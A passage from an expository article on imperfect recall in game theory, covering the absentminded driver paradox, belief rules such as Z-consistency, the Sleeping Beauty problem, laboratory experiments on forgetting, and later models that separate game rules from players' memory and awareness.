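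With perfect recall, it is always enough to check a plan one information set at a time, including sets that the plan does not reach. A player who remembered the first choice would have separate information sets after L and after R. They could see that r is better than l after R, and then that R is better than L at the start. Economists have used this method since Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. They treat a person as a series of "selves", each of which controls only one information set, so a forgetful player's selves can get stuck at L and l.

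### When the two standards agree again

Time consistency and optimality agree in the forgotten-move tree. Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 gives a general condition for this. If two histories in the same information set first diverge at a chance move, the player must have met the same information sets along both. In any tree that meets this condition and has no absentmindedness, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

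The forgotten-move tree meets the condition because its two histories diverge at the player's own move. A pure strategy can reach only one of them, so changing the final choice to suit that history doesn't lower the player's payoff in the other. In the match-nature tree, the two histories diverge at a chance move, after which the player reaches x₁ in one and x₂ in the other. The same pure strategy can reach both, so changing the final choice to raise the payoff in one history can lower it in the other.

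The tree with d₁ and d₂ also violates the condition. No information set reveals the chance move, but the player can still lose knowledge that comes from the plan. Suppose the plan is to continue at d₁ and stop at d₂. At d₁, the player can be sure that chance sent them there first, because otherwise they would have stopped at d₂. Once they continue to d₂, they no longer know whether chance sent them to d₁ or d₂ first.

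Kaneko and Kline (1995) introduced A-loss recall, a memory condition weaker than perfect recall, in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall*. Suppose one history in a player's information set I comes after that player's action c at information set J. Perfect recall requires every other history in I to come after c at J too. A-loss recall allows another history in I to lack that action, but only if the two histories contain different actions by the player at some information set K. Kline (2005) explains in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games* that, under A-loss recall, a player may forget what they learned only if they also forget something they did.

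Suppose a coin lies under a cup and the player calls heads or tails. A wrong call ends the game. After a correct call, the player sees the coin and can stop or continue. A player who continues forgets both the coin and the call, then makes a final choice. The two histories that reach this choice split at the coin toss and pass through different information sets, so Piccione and Rubinstein's condition fails. A-loss recall holds because the player called heads in one history and tails in the other. A player who remembers planning to call heads can work out both the call and the coin.

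Kaneko and Kline showed that the information in mixed strategies fully makes up for the lack of perfect recall if and only if A-loss recall holds. In the match-nature tree, by contrast, a player who remembers a plan to continue in both cases cannot infer the chance move from it.

An earlier paper by Kline, *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002), showed that the two standards also agree whenever the player has A-loss recall. The match-nature tree, the tree with d₁ and d₂, and the absentminded driver's tree all lack A-loss recall.

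### The driver changes plans

The driver gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for passing both. Among plans that don't randomize, the best is to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. But on reaching an exit, a driver with this plan thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would give 2 on average, so the driver wants to leave.

The driver may then reason that they would also have left at any earlier exit, so this must be the first one. Leaving there has a payoff of 0, so they should continue after all, which makes the reasoning circular.

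Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two plausible principles conflict. The first is that a person need not recheck an optimal plan unless their information or preferences have changed. The driver's preferences have not changed, and the driver already knew for certain that an exit would come. The second principle is that a person should always maximize expected payoff given their present beliefs.

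Randomizing does not remove the conflict. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff at the start is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which gives an average payoff of 4/3.

Now suppose that the driver reaches an exit and believes it is the first with probability α. If they continue with probability p from now on, they expect

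α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. It equals the original 2/3 only if α = 1, when the driver is certain this is the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein think such certainty would be unreasonable. A driver who follows the plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so α should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. At that value, the driver wants to leave with probability 2/3, twice the planned figure.

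Adopting the new figure as the plan would not settle the matter, because it would change the driver's beliefs again.

| Planned probability of leaving | Belief that this is the first exit | Probability of leaving that now looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| 5/9 | 9/13 | 5/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Only a plan to leave with probability 5/9 is time consistent. It averages 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from the best plan. (Piccione and Rubinstein's reply once gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but the calculation shows that it is the probability of leaving.)

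The formula also shows where the pressure to leave comes from. With α = 3/5, the driver's expected payoff is 3/5 times

(4p − 3p²) + (2/3)(4 − 3p).

The first part is the value of the whole trip, which the driver maximized before setting out. The second part is the value of the trip from the second exit onwards, weighted by the chance of getting that far. The first part already includes that stretch, so the driver counts it twice. Leaving at the second exit is better than continuing, so the extra weight makes leaving look more attractive than it did at the start.

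An absentminded player may want to change plans even when the best plan involves no randomness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the player can visit d₁ twice and then moves at d₂. Choosing L all three times pays 1. Choosing L, then R at the second visit to d₁, then R at d₂ pays 3. Every other sequence pays 0. The best plan is always to choose L. At d₁, however, the player thinks this is equally likely to be the first or second visit, so choosing R from now on would pay 1.5 on average, more than the 1 from continuing to choose L.

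### How sure should the driver be of the place?

The belief of 3/5 comes from a rule based on frequency. If the driver made the trip many times, three in every five exits they reached would be first exits. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs consistent with the strategy. For a history h in an information set, the rule divides the probability of reaching h by the sum of the probabilities of reaching each history in the set. With absentmindedness this sum can exceed 1, so the rule only looks like Bayes' formula, the standard rule for updating probabilities.

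They also find another rule, Z-consistency, reasonable. It divides the probability of each complete play equally among that play's visits to the information set. Suppose the driver leaves with probability 1/2 at each exit.

- Half of all trips end at the first exit, and the driver has one visit on each of them. These trips contribute 1/2 to the belief in being at the first exit.
- The other half include both exits. They contribute 1/4 to the first exit and 1/4 to the second.

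The driver should then believe with probability 3/4 that this is the first exit, compared with 2/3 under the frequency rule. The two rules always agree when there is no absentmindedness. Switching rules does not remove the driver's conflict. If the plan is to leave with probability 1/3, Z-consistency assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, and the driver would still rather leave with probability 7/12.

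Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on which rule is right, but they show that a player who uses Z-consistency can be exploited by a kind of money pump, a series of bets that each look good but lose money on average. In their example, chance goes left or right with equal probability. The player moves once after left and twice after right, cannot tell the three occasions apart, and always continues. The frequency rule gives each occasion a probability of 1/3, while Z-consistency gives 1/2 to the occasion after left and 1/4 to each of the two after right.

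On each occasion, someone offers the player a bet that wins $1.10 if chance went left and loses $1 if it went right. A player with Z-consistent beliefs expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. After left they win $1.10 once, but after right they lose $1 twice, so they lose 45 cents on average. A player who uses the frequency rule expects to lose 30 cents on each bet and refuses.

The argument assumes that the player evaluates each bet separately. A player with Z-consistent beliefs could instead reason that if they accept now, they will accept every time. Accepting would then mean winning $1.10 or losing $2 with equal probability, and the player would refuse. The money pump is therefore an objection to combining Z-consistency with separate evaluation, not to Z-consistency by itself.

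Three years later, philosophers began to argue about the same tree under the name "the Sleeping Beauty problem." Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? The frequency rule gives 1/3 and Z-consistency gives 1/2.

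The philosopher Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). The researchers could wait until after Monday's awakening to toss the coin, so if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If she learned instead that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. So her three possible awakenings are equally probable, and the coin lands heads in only one of them. David Lewis defended 1/2, arguing that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing relevant to the coin when she does. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, credit Elga with starting a prolific literature on beliefs under absentmindedness.

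### What does the driver control?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was any paradox or inconsistency. They argued that a driver at one exit can determine only what happens there. The driver knows that the same reasoning applies at both exits, but this does not give them control over both. They should therefore treat their behaviour at the other exit as fixed.

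On this view, a driver who planned to leave with probability 1/3 has no reason to change the plan. The driver believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first exit, and expects to leave with probability 1/3 at any later exit.

- Leaving now pays 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 8/5.
- Continuing now pays 1 at the second exit. At the first it leads to the second, where the driver gets 4 one time in three and 1 otherwise, an average of 2. Overall, continuing also averages 8/5.

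Both actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to deviate from the planned randomization. With any other planned probability of leaving, one action would be strictly better, and the driver would want to deviate.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this approach as "modified multiself" consistency, crediting discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. In it, the driver has a "twin self" at the other exit, who keeps to the plan whatever the driver does now. They state in Proposition 3 that every optimal strategy passes this test in any decision problem.

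This is because shifting a tiny amount of probability from one action to another at an information set changes the expected payoff by very nearly the sum of the effects of making the shift at each visit separately. Each visit is weighted in proportion to the probability of reaching it, which is how the frequency rule assigns beliefs. So if a change at a single visit looked profitable under those beliefs, a small enough shift at every visit would have improved the original plan, and the plan could not have been optimal.

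The result depends on the frequency rule. A driver who assigns the Z-consistent probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit would expect 4/3 from leaving and 5/3 from continuing, so would never leave.

The converse of Proposition 3 is false. In the forgotten-move tree, the plan L and l passes the test even though R and r is better. Aumann and colleagues respond that an absentminded player can coordinate their actions only at the planning stage. The player therefore needs to choose a good plan in advance, and reasoning at an exit can then confirm it.

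Piccione and Rubinstein found these assumptions plausible but saw no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the model. Aumann and colleagues had said that the driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control his choice at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process convinces the driver that a change of mind now is a one-off, when identical circumstances will lead him to the same reasoning later.

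Several other responses support leaving with probability 1/3. Gilboa's two agents do so in their symmetric equilibrium, and the driver's plan passes Battigalli's test because the plan reaches the only information set. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern assumed that the driver reconsiders only on first reaching the information set. Then α = 1, and the best probability of leaving is 1/3, as planned.

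Piccione and Rubinstein suggested a possible reason for Halpern's assumption. A driver who wants to change the plan may infer that this is the first exit, because a driver at the second exit would already have changed it at the first. But they objected that, by the same reasoning, a driver who reconsiders and still wants to keep the plan should infer that this could be the second exit.

Lipman doubted that there was one true model and described an approach in which the driver assumes that the strategy they choose now will also apply at every later exit. This approach gives a different answer, and the only consistent strategy is to leave with probability 5/9.

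To show that the difficulty remains, Piccione and Rubinstein imagined a computer program that works out the rational strategy for the driver. At each exit, the driver can type Y to follow the program's answer, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other probability p* at this exit and any later one. It seems that a rational driver should always trust the program and type Y.

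Suppose the program's answer is to leave one time in three, and the driver would have typed Y at any earlier exit. Typing Y to keep that answer has an expected payoff of 1.6, but typing N to replace it has an expected payoff of 1.8 if p*, the new probability of driving on, is 1/3. The only answer the driver would never want to replace is to leave with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein added that it would be easy to invent a different test that this answer fails.

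The calculation in favour of N assumes that the driver can control what they do at a later exit, but treats what they did at an earlier one as fixed. This is coherent if the driver can install a new program that will run at later exits. The original story includes no such device, so Aumann and colleagues' assumption is more natural for the driver it describes. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that committing to the original plan was "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

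They also suggested that expected payoff might be the wrong standard for choosing at an exit. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, a person is uncertain about states of the world that do not depend on what the person does. But whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what they did at the first, and the same decision rule governs both exits.

### The value of the trip at an exit

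Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out a puzzle that arises even if the driver never considers changing plans. At the start, the best plan is worth 4/3, so the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At the first exit they come to, the driver would value the same plan at 8/5 and refuse that price, even though they knew from the start that they would reach an exit.

| How the trip ends | Probability at the start | Exits visited | Probability when weighted by visits | Payoff |
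|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 3/9 | 1 | 3/15 | 0 |
| Home | 2/9 | 2 | 4/15 | 4 |
| Motel | 4/9 | 2 | 8/15 | 1 |

The frequency rule gives extra weight to trips that pass two exits, which are the only trips with positive payoffs. Grove and Halpern observed that the value stays at 4/3 if the driver instead divides each trip's probability equally among its visits, as in Z-consistency, and keeps the original probabilities of the endings.

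Under the divided probabilities, the driver is at the first exit with probability 2/3, and half of that probability comes from trips that end there. A driver who learned that this was the first exit would therefore have to believe that they were about to leave with probability 1/2, even though their plan is to leave with probability 1/3.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that such changes in value have nothing to do with the driver's paradox. Their passenger does not decide where to go. Half of all trips end at A, a quarter at B and a quarter at C. Every trip passes X, and only trips to B and C pass Y. At both places the passenger, who cannot tell X from Y, can buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the trip ends at C.

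A ticket is worth $25 at the start and at X, so it is a bad buy at either point. At Y it is worth $50. A passenger who buys whenever they get the chance gains $5 a trip on average, since they pay for one ticket on trips to A and two on trips to B or C, and collect $200 at C. The passenger can therefore sensibly refuse a ticket at the start and later accept one on the same terms. The later offer is worth more because the passenger may be at Y.

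The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reached a similar conclusion about the driver in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*. The driver's evaluation of a strategy does change on the road, as circumstances change in a way the driver fully expected. Rabinowicz argued that this only seems to give the driver a reason to abandon the strategy.

### What people do in the laboratory

People face versions of the driver's problem. *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* reports that two of its authors have mothers who take daily blood pressure pills and often cannot remember whether they have already taken that day's. The problem is hard to study in experiments because experimenters must make people forget on demand.

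Huck and Müller avoided it by having pairs of people play Gilboa's version. In *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, Deck and Sarangi (2006) report that pairs who stayed together settled into the better-paid equilibrium, in which one player leaves and the other continues. They also caution that having a partner may affect the results, because people may care about the partner's earnings or want to let the partner decide.

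In their own experiment, Deck and Sarangi used distraction to make individuals forget. Students worked on handheld computers in busy places such as the student union. Every five seconds they saw a road map with three payoffs and chose whether to leave the road or stay on it, while also matching letters for ten cents each. Each map appeared twice, and the first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a later phase, the students made a single choice for each map that applied at both exits. The students did forget, and a substantial number behaved as the paradox predicts.

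Levati and colleagues saw a flaw in this comparison. On the road, a student could leave at one exit and continue at the other, but a student who made a single choice in advance could not. With payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, for example, the best single choice is always to continue, while a driver who can randomize separately at each exit should continue with probability 2/3. A difference between the two phases therefore need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

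In their own experiment, 144 students in Jena used the same method to randomize in both stages. They filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it. In the planning stage, they filled one urn per map, which served for both exits. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the students filled an urn each time, with no time limit. The map appeared again even if the computer had drawn "exit" at the first exit, but the second decision then had no effect.

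The experiment had two versions of forgetting. In the "induced" version, the first appearance of a map always counted as the first exit, and the students had to rely on memory. In the "imposed" version, the computer decided at random which of the two decisions applied to which exit, so memory could not help. Half the students in each version also guessed which exit they were at and bet on that guess.

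One map had the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, for which the best plan is to continue with probability 67 per cent. The average probabilities of continuing were:

| Version | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|
| Induced, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Induced, without guesses | 77% | 53% |
| Imposed, with guesses | 74% | 69% |
| Imposed, without guesses | 80% | 76% |

Students continued less often in the action stage than they had planned, in all four groups and on all ten maps where Piccione and Rubinstein's argument predicts a change of plan. The difference was significant at the 10 per cent level in 37 of the 40 comparisons. Averaged over these maps, the probability of continuing in the action stage was 69 per cent of the planned figure in the induced version and 85 per cent in the imposed one.

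The imposed version is the cleaner test. In the induced version, students could reason that maps late in the session were probably appearing for the second time, and sensibly leave more often. They did leave more often as the session went on, although Levati and colleagues estimate that actually remembering individual maps had an effect of only 2 to 3 per cent. Neither that reasoning nor memory of individual maps can explain the smaller drop in the imposed version.

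Some of it may come from guessing. With the driver's payoffs, students in the imposed version continued with probability 75 per cent when they guessed they were at the first exit and 59 per cent when they guessed the second, although their guesses were no more accurate than a coin toss. Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes act as if they knew which exit they were at, which Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis does not predict.

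## Does the definition describe a player's memory or the rules of the game?

In one version of Levati and colleagues' experiment, the students had to rely on memory, and in the other, the computer hid the order of the exits. Both versions have the same game tree, with the two exits in one information set, so the tree doesn't show whether the player forgot the order or the rules kept it hidden.

The dispute is over whether a condition on information sets can express remembering at all. No one in it has shown that Osborne and Rubinstein's definition is inconsistent. Kuhn explained perfect recall as something the rules allow. Battigalli (1997) reported that game theorists, especially after Selten's 1975 article, regarded it as an assumption about rationality. Osborne and Rubinstein's definition only compares records and mentions neither rules nor rationality.

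### What information sets leave out

Piccione and Rubinstein ended their first paper with some kinds of imperfect recall that their model could not represent. In one, the driver recognises the first exit on reaching it but, at the second, does not know which exit it is. The driver would be unsure at both exits if they shared an information set, and sure at both if they did not. To represent this driver, a model has to specify separately which exits seem possible at each one: only the first exit at the first, and both exits at the second.

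At the second exit, such a driver could reason that they would have recognised the first, so this must be the second. To stay unsure, they must either not know how their own memory works or fail to draw the conclusion. Piccione and Rubinstein list an imperfect ability to make inferences as a separate problem. A driver at the seventeenth exit who has forgotten passing the sixteenth gets the same information set as one who has a perfect picture of every intersection in mind but can't work out that this is the seventeenth.

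People can also influence what they remember, for example by writing things down. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude this by assuming that the player has no external device for keeping track, so they don't have to weigh the benefits of more memory against its drawbacks.

Their list also includes partial memory of one's own strategy. An information set shows which histories a player can't tell apart, but not whether the player remembers what they planned to do.

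### Knowing which plan one is following

Joseph Halpern took up this problem in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), and Halpern and Pass later restated his argument using the match-nature tree. The best plan in that tree is to stop after left, continue after right, and then choose R. Suppose the player always knows which plan they are following and may change it.

- Chance goes left. The player drops the original plan and decides to continue and choose L.
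- At the final choice after left, the player is therefore following the new plan.
- If chance had gone right, the player would have kept the original plan and would be following it at the final choice.
- So a player who knows the current plan knows which way chance went.

The two histories at the final choice lie in the same information set, which is supposed to mean that the player cannot tell them apart. But the player doesn't need to remember the chance move, because it can be inferred from the plan. Halpern concluded that the information sets describe this player's knowledge poorly.

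The argument works only if the player can change plans and remembers having done so. A player who knows the plan but cannot change it follows the same plan at both histories, so knowing it does not help the player tell the histories apart. A player who can change plans but forgets having done so has no reason to expect to carry out the second half of the revision.

Forgetting the plan can lower a player's payoff even if the player never wants to revise it. With the original payoffs, the player can recover a forgotten plan by working out the best one again, since there is only one. Halpern and Pass make the tree symmetric by setting the payoff at 3 for a correct match after either chance move and −6 for a mismatch, while stopping still gives 2. There are now two best plans, which are to stop after left and match right, or to stop after right and match left. A player who continues and then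 forgets which plan they chose cannot work out whether to pick L or R. Guessing gives −1.5 on average, so Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might stop after either chance move.

| The player at the final choice | Best course | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the current plan and was free to change it | Always continue, then match | 3 |
| Knows the plan but could not change it | Continue after one chance move only, then match | 2.5 |
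| Has forgotten the plan | Always stop | 2 |

All three players have the same tree with the same information sets. The third could get back to 2.5 by always breaking ties the same way, for example in favour of L, but would have to be sure of applying the same rule both times. The tree does not specify this either.

Halpern's remedy was a richer model. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, it borrows from work on knowledge in computer science and adds a language for stating what the player knows about the strategy in use. The modeller then has to state whether the player knows the current plan at the final choice, instead of leaving readers to assume an answer. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that no other response to their paper tried to enrich the model in this way. Some of the other participants thought the standard tree could handle these questions.

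### Describing the rules without the players

Halpern and Pass observe that in the middle of a bridge game most people do not remember the complete bidding and every card played, although all of it happened in front of them. A game tree that represents what these people know would have to put many histories into one information set. Experts would need a different tree, although they play by the same rules.

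Battigalli and Generoso object to this mixture. They propose a "separation principle", which requires a description of the rules that does not depend on who is playing. A company, for example, can write down how a committee takes decisions before anyone knows who will sit on it. Economists already treat tastes separately. The rules may specify how much money each player gets, and the modeller adds each player's attitude to risk afterwards. Battigalli and Generoso think memory should also be a separate component.

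In their model, the rules consist of messages and actions. After each move, some or all players receive a message that specifies what they can do next and may include information about what has happened. From a player's point of view, the game so far is a list of the messages they have received and the actions they have taken. The rules alone determine this list, which is written F(h) at history h.

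Memory is a second object, M. For each list that a player might have experienced, M gives the set of lists that the player cannot rule out afterwards. A player with perfect memory can rule out every list except the true one. At history h, the player considers h′ possible if

F(h′) is in M(F(h)).

The one restriction Battigalli and Generoso impose on memory is that players never forget the latest message. A player who forgot it might not know which actions were available.

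In chess, the rules about what information players receive can vary without changing the game tree. In a friendly game over the board with no written record, each player sees every move and the resulting position but gets no reminder of earlier moves. In a tournament or on a website, the players can also consult a complete list of the moves so far. In blind chess, they hear only the latest move and have to work out the position.

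| Form of chess | What the rules provide at each turn | What the player has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly game over the board | The latest move and the position | How the position arose |
| Tournament or online | The latest move, the position and all earlier moves | Nothing |
| Blind chess | The latest move | All earlier moves |

The usual tree for chess is the same for all three forms of the game, with one history in each information set. For a player with a poor memory, this tree is accurate only for the second form. In blind chess, a player who has lost track of the pieces may also not know which moves are legal. Battigalli and Generoso suggest that the rules could let players announce any move but make them lose the game if the move is illegal.

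They call feedback "cumulative" if every new message repeats everything the player has seen and done. Feedback is cumulative in online chess but not in the other two forms.

Their example of a failure of memory is called "Did I lock the door?" Alice either locks her door or doesn't, leaves home, and then cannot remember which she did. She can go back and check or carry on. The tree has the same shape as the forgotten-move tree, with "locked" and "not locked" in one information set at the second choice. Alice's two lists of messages and actions differ, because only one includes locking the door. Under the rules, she therefore had enough information to tell the two histories apart, but she forgot it.

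If the lock sent its current status to her phone, Alice would have two information sets at her second choice, even though her memory would be the same. If a flatmate had been responsible for locking up, and Alice and the flatmate counted as one player, as on Isbell's reading, the information set would still contain both histories, although neither person had forgotten anything.

### When perfect recall amounts to perfect memory

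Battigalli and Generoso use Osborne and Rubinstein's definition and prove that, in their own model, a tree has perfect recall if and only if some flow of messages to players with perfect memory generates its information sets.

One direction assumes that players have perfect memory. If two histories lie in the same information set, the player has the same list of messages and actions at both. The lists also agree at every earlier stage, so the player passed through the same information sets and took the same actions in them, which makes the two records equal.

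Conversely, take a tree with perfect recall and let the message at each history be the name of the player's information set. The list of messages and actions is then the player's record with the current information set at the end. Perfect recall implies that two histories share an information set exactly when these lists are equal. So a player who remembers every message and action can distinguish two histories exactly when they lie in different information sets.

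The theorem does not imply that everyone who plays such a game has a perfect memory. Cumulative feedback also produces perfect recall, however bad the players' memories are, because the latest message contains everything they might have forgotten. A tree with perfect recall may therefore describe players who remember everything or players who keep receiving reminders under the rules. Kuhn's phrase about what the rules allow players to remember fits the second case better.

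Reminders can make the latest message in a long game very complicated, and Battigalli and Generoso acknowledge that they assume players can take it in. A complete list of moves, for example, is not much use to a chess player with three seconds left.

### How ordinary forgetting produces absentmindedness

Some game theorists regard absentmindedness as a sign that the modeller has specified the information sets badly. In Battigalli and Generoso's model, it results from an ordinary limit on memory. The absentminded driver receives the message "You are at a crossing" at both exits. The list of messages and actions so far is "crossing" at the first exit and "crossing, continue, crossing" at the second, but a driver who retains only the latest message can't tell the exits apart.

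A short memory alone would not keep a driver from knowing which exit he has reached. Battigalli and Generoso define one type of player who remembers only the last few items but still knows how many there have been, and a driver of this type would know the exit from the count.

Other kinds of memory have different effects:

- Someone with "statistical memory" remembers each item and how often it occurred, but not the order. After three rounds of an auction, a bidder who hears only the latest winning price each time would know all three prices and which was the latest, but not which of the other two came first.
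- Someone with "range memory" remembers which items occurred, but neither the order nor how often. On a motorway with seventeen identical exits, this driver would recognise the first, because they would not remember ever having continued. From the second exit on, they would know that they had passed at least one exit but not how many.
- Someone with "emotional memory" retains only the items that had some emotional weight when they occurred.

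The model also covers cases that information sets cannot represent. An information set always contains the actual history, so the player never rules out what really happened. But Alice might be certain that she locked the door when she did not, and in Battigalli and Generoso's terms, her memory then excludes the true list. The model can also represent the driver who recognizes the first exit but is unsure at the second which exit it is. In that case, M gives one list at the first exit and two at the second.

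In the published version of their paper (2024), Battigalli and Generoso say that the framework can represent "a wide array of cognitive limitations". The 2022 working paper contains a more specific theorem, that every possible arrangement of information sets can be generated by some combination of messages and memory. It is enough for each message to be the name of the current information set and for the player to remember only the latest message.

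The theorem also doesn't let us infer how good players' memories are from the information sets alone. This construction can produce any tree from players who remember only the latest message, and a tree with perfect recall can also come from players who remember everything. To separate the rules from memory, we need to know more about the situation than the tree contains.

The framework also does little to solve Halpern's problem, because a player's list contains messages and actions but no plans. To represent a player who remembers or forgets a plan, the modeller would have to treat choosing the plan as an action or add something else to the list.

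### What players learn while others are moving

Information sets normally cover only the points where a player has a decision to make. Battigalli and Generoso call a player "active" when the player has at least two actions to choose from, and "alert" when the player receives a message. A player can be alert without being active.

They illustrate this with a committee of four. Ann, the chair, can drop the matter, send it straight to Dave, or put it to Bob and Chloe, who vote at the same time for U or D. If both vote U, the matter is settled. If both vote D, it goes to Dave, who gets the same message and the same choice as if Ann had sent it straight to him. If they split, Dave learns there was no agreement and breaks the tie.

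When Dave gets the message about D, he does not know whether Bob and Chloe have voted, so his information set contains one history in which they have and one in which they have not. This depends on Dave hearing nothing while they vote. Suppose he also received a note reading "Ann just moved" whenever Ann turned to Bob and Chloe. Battigalli and Generoso point out that he could then tell whether they had voted by counting his messages. He would have two if they had and one if they had not, so his information set would split in two.

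Suppose Dave receives the note but forgets it before he has to decide. The two histories are again in the same information set, this time because he forgot. Yet Osborne and Rubinstein's condition still holds. Dave has made no earlier move in either history, so both records are empty and equal. The condition would also hold if Chloe voted first and Dave saw her vote but forgot it before having to break a tie.

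Battigalli and Generoso's version of the definition closes this gap. In their model, a player's record includes every information set at which the player was alert, with "wait" as the action if there was nothing to choose. Dave's record then includes reading the note in one history but not the other, so perfect recall fails.

The approach also works for Selten's horse. Player 3 receives no message when player 1 goes across, so they have nothing to forget before moving.

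Whether Dave forgot the note or never received it makes no difference to his choice of strategy, because he knows the same things when he acts. But what inactive players know matters for some other questions. People may feel dread or hope while they wait for others to decide, and players may learn about one another from how a game ends. In the card game, the rules might or might not require player 1 to show the card after folding. The information sets are the same either way, because nobody moves after a fold, but over many games player 2 would learn much more about player 1's habits if the card were shown. The difference matters in theories of "self-confirming equilibrium", in which players' beliefs only have to fit what they observe.

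### Players who have not thought of everything

Games with unawareness need several trees, because everyone who has an information set in a tree can consider all its branches. The largest tree contains every physically possible move. A player at one of its nodes may have an information set in a smaller tree, which leaves out actions the player has not thought of.

The classical definition compares histories within an information set and takes for granted that the actual history is one of them. With unawareness it may not be. Foo and Schipper therefore also compare the actual node with the nodes that the player considers possible. Let h(n) be the player's information set at node n, which may lie in a smaller tree, and let E(n) be the player's record on the way to n. Perfect recall requires that

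E(n′) = E(n) for every n′ in h(n).

This looks like Osborne and Rubinstein's condition, except that n itself may lie outside h(n), and the information sets in a record can come from different trees. Together with their other assumptions, it implies that a player's awareness can grow during a game but never shrink, so a player who has thought of an action cannot later be unaware that it exists.

In March 2025, Foo and Schipper proved that the more familiar half of Kuhn's theorem carries over. If a player has perfect recall in this sense, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral strategy. They proved this for two kinds of equivalence. One concerns the nodes a strategy reaches in each tree, including the smaller trees that players have in mind, and the other concerns what actually happens.

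They also found a counterexample to the other half, the claim that equivalence implies perfect recall. A single player makes two choices in a row. At the first, she can go left or right, but she has never thought of going right. If she does go right, she doesn't notice and believes she went left. Her actual record contains "right", while the record at the node she considers possible contains "left", so perfect recall fails. But none of her strategies can select "right" at the first choice, since she is unaware of it. What remains is so simple that every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behavioral one.

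Foo and Schipper compare her to a fighter pilot who presses the wrong button during a dogfight and never realises it. They ask whether perfect recall should exclude such cases, since the pilot has not forgotten anything in the usual sense. They answer that they want a benchmark of rational play, and that people can only choose intentionally among actions they can conceive of. They leave open the possibility of a weaker definition for studying mistakes like the pilot's.

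In a revised version from April 2026, Foo and Schipper point out that a player who forgets nothing but lacks the concepts to explain how they got somewhere may invent a past that fits. Perfect recall does not rule this out, and the revised paper shows by example that even the familiar half of the theorem depends on excluding it. They therefore add a condition called "nondelusion", which requires that whatever tree the player has in mind include a counterpart of the actual node, and that the player consider that counterpart possible.

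Nondelusion excludes the pilot example, because the smaller tree has no counterpart of the node after "right". But the other half of Kuhn's theorem still fails. To restore it, Foo and Schipper must assume that each player's awareness stays constant along every path, although different players may be aware of different things. They call this a strong condition, but based on another example, they believe it cannot be weakened. It excludes games in which a player discovers a new action partway through, and such games are a large part of the reason for studying unawareness.

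### When the differences do not matter

The classical definition has a good defence against most of these objections, and much of that defence comes from its critics. In a 2021 version of their paper, Battigalli and Generoso noted that different flows of messages can produce the same tree with perfect recall. They regard these differences as "immaterial" if the players have perfect memory and this is common knowledge. For example, it does not matter then whether a chess player knows the earlier moves from memory or from a screen.

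The same is true of Halpern's objection. Suppose that a player with perfect recall knows the current plan and can revise it at any information set. Two histories in the same information set have the same record, so whatever led the player to change plans in one would have done so in the other. The current plan is the same at both, and knowing it reveals nothing about which history has occurred. (If the player tosses a coin to decide whether to change plans, the plan may reveal how the coin landed, but that has no bearing on the history either.)

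Forgetting the plan is harmless too, at least for a player acting alone. Halpern and Pass note that a rational player with perfect recall can work out the best plan again at each information set. If several plans are equally good, any of them will do, because the player knows their earlier actions and can choose what goes best with them. Piccione and Rubinstein say more generally that when a single decision maker has perfect recall, it does not matter when they make decisions or whether they can revise them.

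The defence relies on good memory and on common knowledge of it. Everyone has to know that the others remember, know that the others know this, and so on. A bridge player who suspects that an opponent has forgotten the bidding may play differently even if the opponent remembers it, and the classical game tree cannot represent this suspicion.

The defence also doesn't cover trees in which perfect recall fails, which were Piccione and Rubinstein's target from the beginning. Suppose Alice always plans to lock her door. If she remembers the plan and trusts herself to have followed it, she can conclude that the door is locked and carry on, even though her information set also contains the history in which she left it open. If she has forgotten the plan, or doubts that she followed it, she may have to go back and check. The tree is the same in both cases. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with the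 economist Ken Binmore that the right way to handle such cases would remain mysterious until there were satisfactory models of how players compute their decisions.

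## Which equilibrium concepts still work when players forget?

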